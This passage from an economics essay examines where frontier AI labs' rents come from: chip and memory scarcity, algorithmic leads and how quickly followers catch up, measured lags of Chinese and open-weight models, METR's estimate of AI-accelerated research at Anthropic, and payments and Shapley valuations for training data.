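A lab can charge a premium for a new model, by the token or by the finished task, only until someone else can offer the same thing. How long that takes depends partly on where the lead came from. A lead from chips that others can't get lasts as long as the shortage, though the lab may have to share the gain with its chip supplier. If its researchers found a better method, the lab stays ahead until rivals learn it, and its income in the meantime is a quasi-rent. If a lead widened year after year, the rent from it could last, because competition would never wear it away.

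### Chips, wafers and memory

The most direct sign of a chip shortage is the hourly price of renting a chip. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $30,000 and last five years, and the owner could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. The owner needs about $7,900 a year, or 90 cents an hour. If power, space and staff add 60 cents an hour and customers rent the chip 80 percent of the time, the break-even price is about $1.88 an hour, and anything above that is scarcity rent. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the break-even price rises to $2.47. An owner charging $2.40 an hour would therefore collect about 52 cents of scarcity rent if the chip lasts five years, but would not break even if it lasts three.

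The direction of the price is therefore better evidence than its level. In spring 2026, on-demand rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo note. Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022 and has since replaced it with faster chips, so its rental price should have been falling. An old chip that gains value is like second-grade land in Ricardo's theory, which begins to earn rent once farmers need third-grade land.

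Chip rents can rise while token prices fall. American businesses paid 41 percent less per token in September 2026 than in March. If better software had meanwhile doubled the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, each chip-hour would have earned 18 percent more revenue.

The shortage begins in chip factories. TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips on its N3 production process, which it also uses for phone and laptop processors. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9 percent of N3 output in 2025 and would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. If total N3 output stayed the same, the supply of AI chips from it would rise almost sevenfold in 2026 but only by half in 2027. AI chip production has grown partly by displacing other products, and by 2027 there would be little left to displace. After that, growth would have to come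 from new factories or newer processes.

Rationing also affects who can enter the market. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the three main memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that newcomers can't get similar contracts in a reasonable time, so a new company with plenty of money and a good chip design might still be unable to get it manufactured. The scarcity rent would then begin to turn into a monopoly rent, because the contracts would keep rivals out even after the shortage eased.

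Supply is still growing fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates the combined capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times that of a year earlier. Some of that growth came at the expense of rivals, but it helps explain why supply still fell short of demand.

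Computing power alone doesn't guarantee a lead, however. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources.

### Nvidia's $600 billion day

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history. A week earlier DeepSeek had released R1, its cheap reasoning model, and over the weekend its app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Investors seem to have concluded that if a Chinese company could train a strong model for a few million dollars, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

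Economists use days like this for event studies, which compare a share's movement with what the rest of the market would have predicted:

abnormal return = R − β × M

A share's abnormal return is its return minus β times the market's return, where β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the S&P 500 fell about 1.5 percent. If β is 2, the market accounts for 3 points of Nvidia's fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −14 percent. Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion, so the abnormal loss was roughly $490 billion. This probably understates the loss from the DeepSeek news, which also caused much of the market's fall.

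A share price reflects all the profits investors expect, so the loss is a rough estimate of how much of Nvidia's future rent they thought had vanished. Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell about as much as Nvidia, while Salesforce, a software company that builds on other companies' models, rose. Investors were betting that cheaper training would move the surplus from chip makers to the firms that use AI.

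An event study assumes that prices react when news comes out, but DeepSeek had published the training cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, a month before prices fell. R1 had also been available for a week. The fall may reflect when investors started paying attention more than what they learned that day.

Investors partly changed their minds. Nvidia's shares rose 9 percent the day after the sell-off, recovering more than two fifths of the loss, and had reached a new record by late June. Within weeks of the sell-off, the largest cloud companies announced plans to spend more on data centres, and Nvidia took in $147.8 billion in the nine months after it, compared with $130.5 billion in the whole previous year.

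This is what Song's model predicts when customers respond to cheaper output by using much more of it. DeepSeek's efficiency may not have caused the extra demand, because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer and businesses were adopting AI anyway. But the prediction that cheaper training would quickly destroy the rent on chips was wrong.

### How much of the progress comes from ideas

Researchers often describe a model's ability in terms of effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year could be matched next year with 10²⁵.

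Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. As a rough comparison, if compute grew in proportion to spending, a 6-fold yearly gain from better methods would bring the growth in effective compute to 14.4-fold a year (6 × 2.4), with better methods accounting for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, gives a similar guess that algorithms supply perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress.

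The best inside evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

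Du uses a figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. If that is right, Anthropic built better models a year later with less than a third of the compute. But the figure is a public estimate, so it may be too high for the reason Kaplan gives.

Du also compares the $340 million cost of training GPT-4.5 with the $5.4 million that DeepSeek spent on V3. The two countries' developers paid about the same per operation on average, so Du attributes the 63-fold gap to better design, in particular a "mixture of experts", which activates only the relevant part of a model for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. This design saves a lot of computing, but Du's comparison overstates how much, because part of the gap arose from GPT-4.5 being meant to be a much larger model.

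The switch to reinforcement learning is a clearer example of an idea creating a lead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. OpenAI didn't keep this large advantage for long, since DeepSeek released R1 only months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

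### What it costs to catch up

Goldstein and Salib's theory of fast following depends on how quickly the cost of matching a given model falls. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower t years behind can match the result for

$1 billion ÷ 6ᵗ

Six months later the cost is about $408 million, and after a year it is $167 million. The table compares this with the slower decline that Goldstein and Salib cite, in which the cost halves every eight months.

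| Time behind the leader | Cost at sixfold a year ($ million) | Cost if it halves every eight months ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 639 | 771 |
| 6 months | 408 | 595 |
| 12 months | 167 | 354 |
| 24 months | 28 | 125 |

These are the costs of one successful training run, and a lab spends far more than that on computing. At the average price per operation that Du finds for American developers, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing that didn't serve customers. One such run would be about 3.5 percent of that total, and ten would be about a third. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, including many that failed, and to other research.

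A follower can skip some of this expense. Once a leader has released a reasoning model, followers know that the approach works and don't have to pay for the alternatives that the leader tried and abandoned. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a practice known as distillation. Staff costs are harder to reduce. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff in the same six months, and a follower that wants the same researchers has to outbid the labs that already employ them.

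The arithmetic also leaves out the cost of data, since a follower needs its own hard problems, simulated environments and licensed text. The follower must then pay to serve customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on this in the half-year, about 14 times the $167 million that the formula gives for matching a year-old model. In normal times a follower could cover this cost from its sales. In a shortage it may be unable to rent enough chips at any reasonable price, and the shortage then protects the leader even after the follower has copied its ideas. A developer that publishes its weights avoids this problem by leaving the serving to others.

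The efficiency gains may also be smaller for a small lab. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If the benefit rises steadily between the two sizes, a run a sixth the size of the larger one would still be about 3.3 times as efficient. Scale therefore matters little to a follower one year behind, but a university with a thousandth of the budget would miss much of the gain.

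Secrecy could matter more than scale. The formula assumes that the follower learns every improvement, but leading labs no longer publish many of their methods. When the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it did so to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't yet know everything it knows. Such ideas remain a club good with one member, and the surplus from them lasts until they leak, an employee takes them elsewhere or someone else discovers them.

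### How far behind the followers are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, with performance similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind, on a par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

CAISI used a method from school examinations to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore solves it about 93 percent of the time.

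Most of the gap appears on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones, which could bias it, but it chose its tests before seeing any results. DeepSeek may have chosen which tests to report after seeing its scores.

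CAISI says the American lead tends to be about eight months and doesn't say it is widening. But in a comment under Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a reader who had co-written a proposal for a European AI laboratory cited CAISI's evaluation as a sign that open models are falling further behind.

Other measurements from 2026 give shorter lags, and one suggests that the gap was closing. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)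 counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Measured by | When (2026) | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | September | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Barry (cybersecurity) | October | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
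| Raschka | December | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The rows use different tests, so the fall from eight months to 93 days isn't a trend. The scores are also noisy. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range about 7 points wide. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 in October 2026. At that rate of 12 points in eleven months, a three-month lag would equal about 3 points, less than half the width of the range for a single model.

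Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark is a product of its era and that a single set can't measure the gap over several years. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whatever its scores, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If so, the number of months a follower lags matters less than whether it has become good enough for the work customers pay for.

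The leading closed labs are even closer to one another. Argon scored the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tied for first with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A customer who wants the best model can therefore choose between at least two sellers, which probably limits prices for the best models more than a Chinese model several months behind does.

Leaders can keep earning a surplus even when followers catch up quickly. If a follower always takes six months to match the latest model, the premium on each model fades after six months, but by then the leader has released another. The income can continue for years as long as the leader keeps paying for new models. Each model earns a quasi-rent, though Anthropic's losses suggest that by the autumn of 2026 its quasi-rents had not yet covered the cost of staying ahead.

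### Whether faster research makes leads last

This could change if the leaders start improving faster than their followers. METR spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade.

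METR's headline estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back.

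Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that better methods supply two thirds of progress and additional computing one third. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double, since 2.5 × ⅔ + ⅓ = 2. If researchers' time and computing for experiments are equally important in finding new methods, and the experiments don't speed up, effective research labour has to rise by the square of 2.5, or about sixfold. Cotra adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment.

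What this does to a lead depends on whether followers speed up too. Take a leader six months ahead of a follower, with both improving by one unit of ability a month. After a year, the possibilities are:

| Speeds during the year (units a month) | Gap in ability (units) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader 2, follower 1 | 18 | 9 |
| Both 2 | 6 | 3 |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap in ability triples but the lag in months grows by half, so the lag can understate how quickly the lead is widening. If both speed up, the lag halves although the follower is no closer in ability, so a short lag like Raschka's 93 days may overstate how much followers have caught up.

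So far there is little sign of the outcome in the second row. By October 2026 Anthropic's acceleration had been under way for about a year, yet the lags of open-weight models measured since the summer have not exceeded CAISI's eight months. But outsiders can only compare released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the data include its recent internal models. If labs hold their best models back for longer, their real lead is longer than public tests show.

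The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speed may come from catching up with OpenAI. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. In a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger notes that this acceleration was at OpenAI and that Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, in which case its recent speed gives no reason to expect its lead to keep growing.

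METR's figures allow for this explanation. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and it accepted that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated. But the explanation doesn't account for OpenAI's more recent results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures for 13 models and found that its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't be the direct cause. Larger training runs might be, since METR ruled them out only for Anthropic. The test material came entirely from OpenAI's code, which is a narrow sample of what a model learns.

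If two or more labs speed up together, none gains a lasting advantage over the others, though they could all leave everyone else behind. How far ahead they get depends on who has access to the AI that speeds up research. A lab that sells its best model sells the same help to its rivals, including those trying to copy it. It keeps an advantage only through models it hasn't released and the computing power it can afford to run them on.

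Faster research could make chips more important to a lead. Kaplan finds that recent progress came mostly from ideas, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In Cotra's calculation, half of the input to new ideas is human labour, which a well-funded follower can hire. METR found that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. If AI becomes able to do so, that half will run on chips as well, and a lab with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. Meta and xAI, which have had the hardware but not the lead, should then start to catch up, while developers short of chips should fall further behind.

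## What licences, settlements and valuation studies show about training data

AI labs pay for chips and researchers, but they got most of the writing that frontier models learned from for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, point out that developers collected it from the public internet, and they know of no payment to its writers. Critics conclude that part of the labs' income is a return on humanity's written record and belongs to the public. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the public a "co-owner of AI" and want a tax to secure that position.

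The argument about training data combines three claims that need different evidence. The authors' claim is that labs owe money to particular people whose work they used without permission. The commons claim is that the value lies in the whole body of forum answers, encyclopedia entries, books and code, which millions of people built and nobody owns, so any payment should go to the public or to maintaining that shared resource. The exclusivity claim is that a firm earns a rent if it holds data its rivals can't get, whoever wrote it. One of these claims can be true without the others. If every lab copied the same novels, the labs might all owe the novelists money, but the novels would give none of them an advantage over the others.

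### What Anthropic paid for 482,460 books

The largest payment so far, a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, went to owners of book copyrights. In 2024 a group of writers led by Andrea Bartz sued the company, which had downloaded their books from online libraries of pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that a company may train its models on books it has acquired legally, but may not take pirated copies of books it could have bought. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that the ruling on training with legally acquired books still stands, and that dozens of other AI copyright suits are pending.

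Anthropic agreed to settle that summer, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 a work before legal fees and costs. Authors and publishers divide what remains for each work. By April 2026 owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

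Alsup had already ruled that training on a purchased copy was legal, so the writers' strongest claim concerned the downloading of pirated copies. The $3,100 is therefore not the price of training on a book. Anthropic also told the court that it had used no part of the pirated collections to train any model it released commercially. If that is right, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over copies that contributed nothing to the revenue from Claude.

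The two sides agreed on a price for ending a lawsuit. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, though the most common award is $750. For 482,460 works, the total would be $362 million at the common rate and $72 billion at the maximum. The settlement is about 2 percent of that maximum. Martínez-Olguín rejected complaints that it was too low, reasoning that the writers could have lost at trial and that a higher court might have struck down a multibillion-dollar award.

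The payment is also the same for every listed work, whatever its quality or usefulness, and the list includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Owners of other books receive nothing but can still sue. Listed owners can also sue over what Anthropic's models write or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. According to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), some writers consider the money small next to the threat they see from AI.

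### What publishers and platforms sell

Other owners have sold access by contract. Quartz (2026) lists most of the prices below, and The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* gives the Meta figure. Nearly all of these prices come from press reports.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
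| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5–10 million a year |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million |
| Informa (Taylor & Francis) | Microsoft | $10 million at the start |

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly announced data deals. The disclosed amounts add up to $677.3 million, but 57 of the deals have no public price. If those 57 were as large on average as the other 16, the total would be about $3.1 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because large sums are more likely to become public.

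Both totals are small next to what the labs earn and spend. The disclosed $677 million, which covers several years, would have paid for about 11 days of Anthropic's computing in the second quarter of 2026. Even $3.1 billion is less than a fifth of the roughly $17 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. The annual cost of OpenAI's contract with News Corp is roughly 0.4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The Bartz settlement was a larger share, about a third of Anthropic's revenue in the year it agreed to pay. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in the amount of the settlement every eight days.

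These ratios don't show that the labs underpaid, because prices agreed while the law is unsettled depend on the law as much as on the data. Suppose a newspaper archive would add $100 million to the value of a model. The developer would pay only for convenient access if the courts were certain to allow free training on the archive, but up to $100 million if they were certain to forbid it. A developer might also pay $5 million for an archive that adds nothing, to avoid a lawsuit that would cost it $6 million. Jia and colleagues mark several of the deals they list as involving litigation.

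Each deal can also affect how courts apply copyright law, and so the price of later deals. The American doctrine of "fair use" allows some copying without permission, and one test is whether the copying harms the market for the work. Steven Peterson, an economist and expert witness for Anthropic, told a court that a competitive market for training licences would be "impracticable", according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. If no such market can exist, authors can't lose sales in it. Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data*, argues that the licences have undermined this defence. A developer that buys one licence may therefore strengthen the legal case of everyone it hasn't paid, which gives it a reason not to buy text even when the text is worth the price.

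The contracts offer little support for the exclusivity claim, at least for the labs. News Corp sold its content to both OpenAI and Meta, so neither gained something the other lacked. The rent seems to go to the platforms that can shut the labs out. Reddit disclosed contracts worth $203 million, and Jia and colleagues note that none of the money went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit already ran its site for advertising revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported $549 million from advertising and $36 million of "other revenue", which includes data licences (Reddit, 2025). Since the site would have existed without the licences, most of the licence income is rent.

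Only six of the 73 deals share revenue with the people who created the data, and the only payment made public among those six was $2,500. Requiring developers to pay every author could remedy this, but it could also create a different rent, because it would protect the richest labs from new competitors. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of producing ten developers' training data with those developers' annual revenue. The data would have cost more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them and more than all of it for three.

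### How the Shapley value divides the credit

Kandpal and Raffel estimate the value of training text by what it would cost to write again. They assume that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14, a novel $150, and a collection of 10 trillion words about $21 billion. Across 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, writing the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and more for a few. The wage is deliberately low, and the same method values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, though its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

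But the cost of writing a text again doesn't measure how much the text contributes to a model. Writing every duplicate page on the internet again would be very expensive and would add almost nothing. That cost is also not what a developer would have had to pay to bring the text into existence, because people had already written it for readers, employers or their own pleasure. A payment to them now would therefore be an economic rent by definition. Kandpal and Raffel argue from fairness, so this doesn't refute them, but it means the case for paying for past writing can't be based on incentives.

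A more direct measure of contribution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the sources of data joining a project one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds when it arrives. Then average over every order in which they could have joined:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [V(sources before i, plus i) − V(sources before i)]

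Here φᵢ is the share of source i, and V is the value of a model trained on a given set of sources.

Suppose any two of three data sources are enough to train a model worth $90 million, while one alone is worth nothing. Whichever source joins second adds $90 million, and the other two add nothing. Each source comes second in two of the six possible joining orders, so its Shapley value, the average amount it adds across all six, is 2 × $90 million ÷ 6, or $30 million. Its leave-one-out value, the amount the project would lose without it, is zero, because the other two sources could still produce a $90 million model.

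Market prices tend to follow the leave-one-out value. If a developer needs data from only two of three sellers, each seller will accept a low offer to avoid being left out. If the three sold through a single agent, the developer would have to meet the agent's terms or go without a model. Licence prices can therefore be low even when the data as a whole is indispensable.

This example gives all the credit to the data and none to the developer. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing revenue by Shapley value and suggests that the developer could be included as a participant without whom the data is worth nothing. In the example, the developer then adds $90 million whenever at least two sources have joined before it, which happens in half of all possible joining orders. It therefore gets $45 million, and each source gets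 $15 million.

The result depends heavily on how easily one source can replace another:

| Sources available | Sources needed | Developer's share ($ million) | Each source's share ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All 3 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | Any 2 | 45 | 15 |
| 99 | Any 2 | 88.2 | 0.018 |

The data's total share falls from three quarters to 2 percent as substitutes become plentiful, although in every row the model is equally useless without data.

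### What experiments on real models find

An exact Shapley calculation for the 73 deals would require training a separate model on each of the 2⁷³ possible combinations, or about nine billion trillion models. Researchers use approximations instead. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), for example, samples 64 random orders in which to add data and measures the gains on small stand-in models.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one model on a standard collection of educational web pages and another on the same collection without the sites that had asked AI companies not to copy them, which held 8 percent of the text. The average score on ten tests was 42.5 percent with those sites, 42.8 without them, and 42.6 when 1,158 news publishers were also removed. Other sites had often republished the facts on the removed sites. Performance fell in specialised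 areas, above all medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the good material.

These models were very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored 32 percent on a general knowledge test where guessing gets 25. Scores that close to guessing can't show what a frontier model would lose. The result also doesn't show what would happen if most of the web were removed at once. According to a late-2025 essay on licensing, which the copyright scholar Sag summarises online, leading models could not be trained on public-domain and licensed text alone.

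Evidence on books is more mixed. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked models to fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books and found that they did better on books in Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used. To separate the collection's effect from that of a book's fame, they used the pattern of publication years in Books3. Sag replies in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the reported gain of 21 to 23 percent is an artefact of their method and of a very narrow idea of performance. Sag is right that few customers pay for a model's memory of character names. But the effect was larger for less popular books, which suggests that an obscure book has fewer substitutes than a famous one that is widely discussed online. *Stacked from One* (2026) measures something closer to general ability and reports that a model trained without Books3 predicted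 text less well.

Shapley estimates can reveal contributions that copyright does not protect. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimates the values while training a single model, GPT-2, instead of retraining it many times. A passage still helped the model predict a text on the same topic after a complete rewording, although copyright protects the wording and not the topic. About 16 percent of the training collection had a negative value, and removing it made training faster. In the royalty experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, much of it in foreign languages, had a negative value for writing medical abstracts.

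These scores are not yet a sound basis for payments. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) finds that small design choices in the algorithm change both Shapley and leave-one-out scores, so a buyer who controls the algorithm could lower the price. Wang, Deng and colleagues add that an owner could raise its share by submitting several copies of its data. They expect the method to work best with a handful of large owners, since small owners' shares would be tiny and noisy. It would therefore suit a large publisher such as Wiley better than an individual who answers questions on a forum. On this evidence, the commons claim is stronger than the authors' claim, because models need the written record as a whole but hardly any single part of it.

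### Whether AI uses up the commons

Defenders of free training reply that text is non-rival, meaning that a forum answer is as useful to the next reader after a thousand models have trained on it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti show in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society gains when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard it for fear of a rival replacing them. In their model, giving consumers ownership of their data comes close to the best outcome, because they sell it to many buyers while holding back what they want to keep private.

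Non-rivalry is a good argument against exclusive licences, and it weakens the case for charging labs to read existing work. But model weights are as non-rival as the text they were trained on, so a lab that uses this argument to get free data needs another reason to charge for its model. The usual reason is that the margin funds the next model, and authors could also justify charging for their work because the income funds their next book.

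A shared resource can also shrink if people stop adding to it. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen 25 percent relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. They found no significant change in the quality of posts, so the decline wasn't limited to poor questions.

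Not every community has declined. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no decline in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. In 2026 Reddit had 18 percent more daily users than a year earlier, though EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* reported that Google's AI summaries were cutting into Reddit's traffic. However, an increase in users doesn't necessarily mean that people are writing more.

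Some of the questions no longer posted on open sites don't matter, since a programmer who gets a quick answer from a chatbot is better off. But later readers lose out, because the exchange stays in the lab's private records. There it becomes exclusive data, though such data has so far been a weak source of advantage. This gives the public a claim concerning the future supply of open answers. Money spent on keeping open sites alive would not be a rent, because it would pay for something that might otherwise disappear. It isn't clear that licence fees do this, because they go to the platforms, and volunteers who wrote for nothing might not write more for a few dollars.

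### Whether practice has replaced human text

All three claims would weaken if models no longer needed human writing. Goldstein and Salib think that virtual environments for reinforcement learning now matter more than human text, and the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 supports their view. But reinforcement learning started from a model that could already read, write and program because it had trained on human writing.

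The Shapley value credits each input with the average of what it adds across every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model worth $90 million needs both human text and built training environments, and is worthless without either. Because the environments came later, they seem to have added the whole $90 million. In the opposite order, the text would have added it all. Averaging the two orders gives each input $45 million. The text's share of the total therefore need not be small, even if recent progress comes mostly from environments.

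Developers also still use human text, and many of the programming exercises that models practise on start from software and tests that people wrote. Licences are shifting from training towards live access, which can supply recent news that models can't learn through practice. Quartz reports that publishers now get paid when an AI system fetches their content to answer a question, and Meta's contract with News Corp covers current articles as well as archives.

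Reinforcement learning has changed the exclusivity claim most. Every lab can use public text, and a licensed archive seems to add little, but a lab can keep its training environments secret. It owes the engineers and outside experts who build them nothing beyond their fees, and the advantage it gains is a quasi-rent. DeepSeek quickly answered OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests that the early environments were not hard to replace. Environments for work that takes days, or that only a few specialists can check, may be harder to copy.

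## What open-weight models show about AI as a public good

A lab can publish a model's weights while keeping its training environments secret. Publication doesn't change the weights, but the lab can no longer stop others from running them, so the model moves from being a club good towards being a public good. Some developers have published one flagship model and withheld the next. This is somewhat like a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control sort similar things into groups they can compare.

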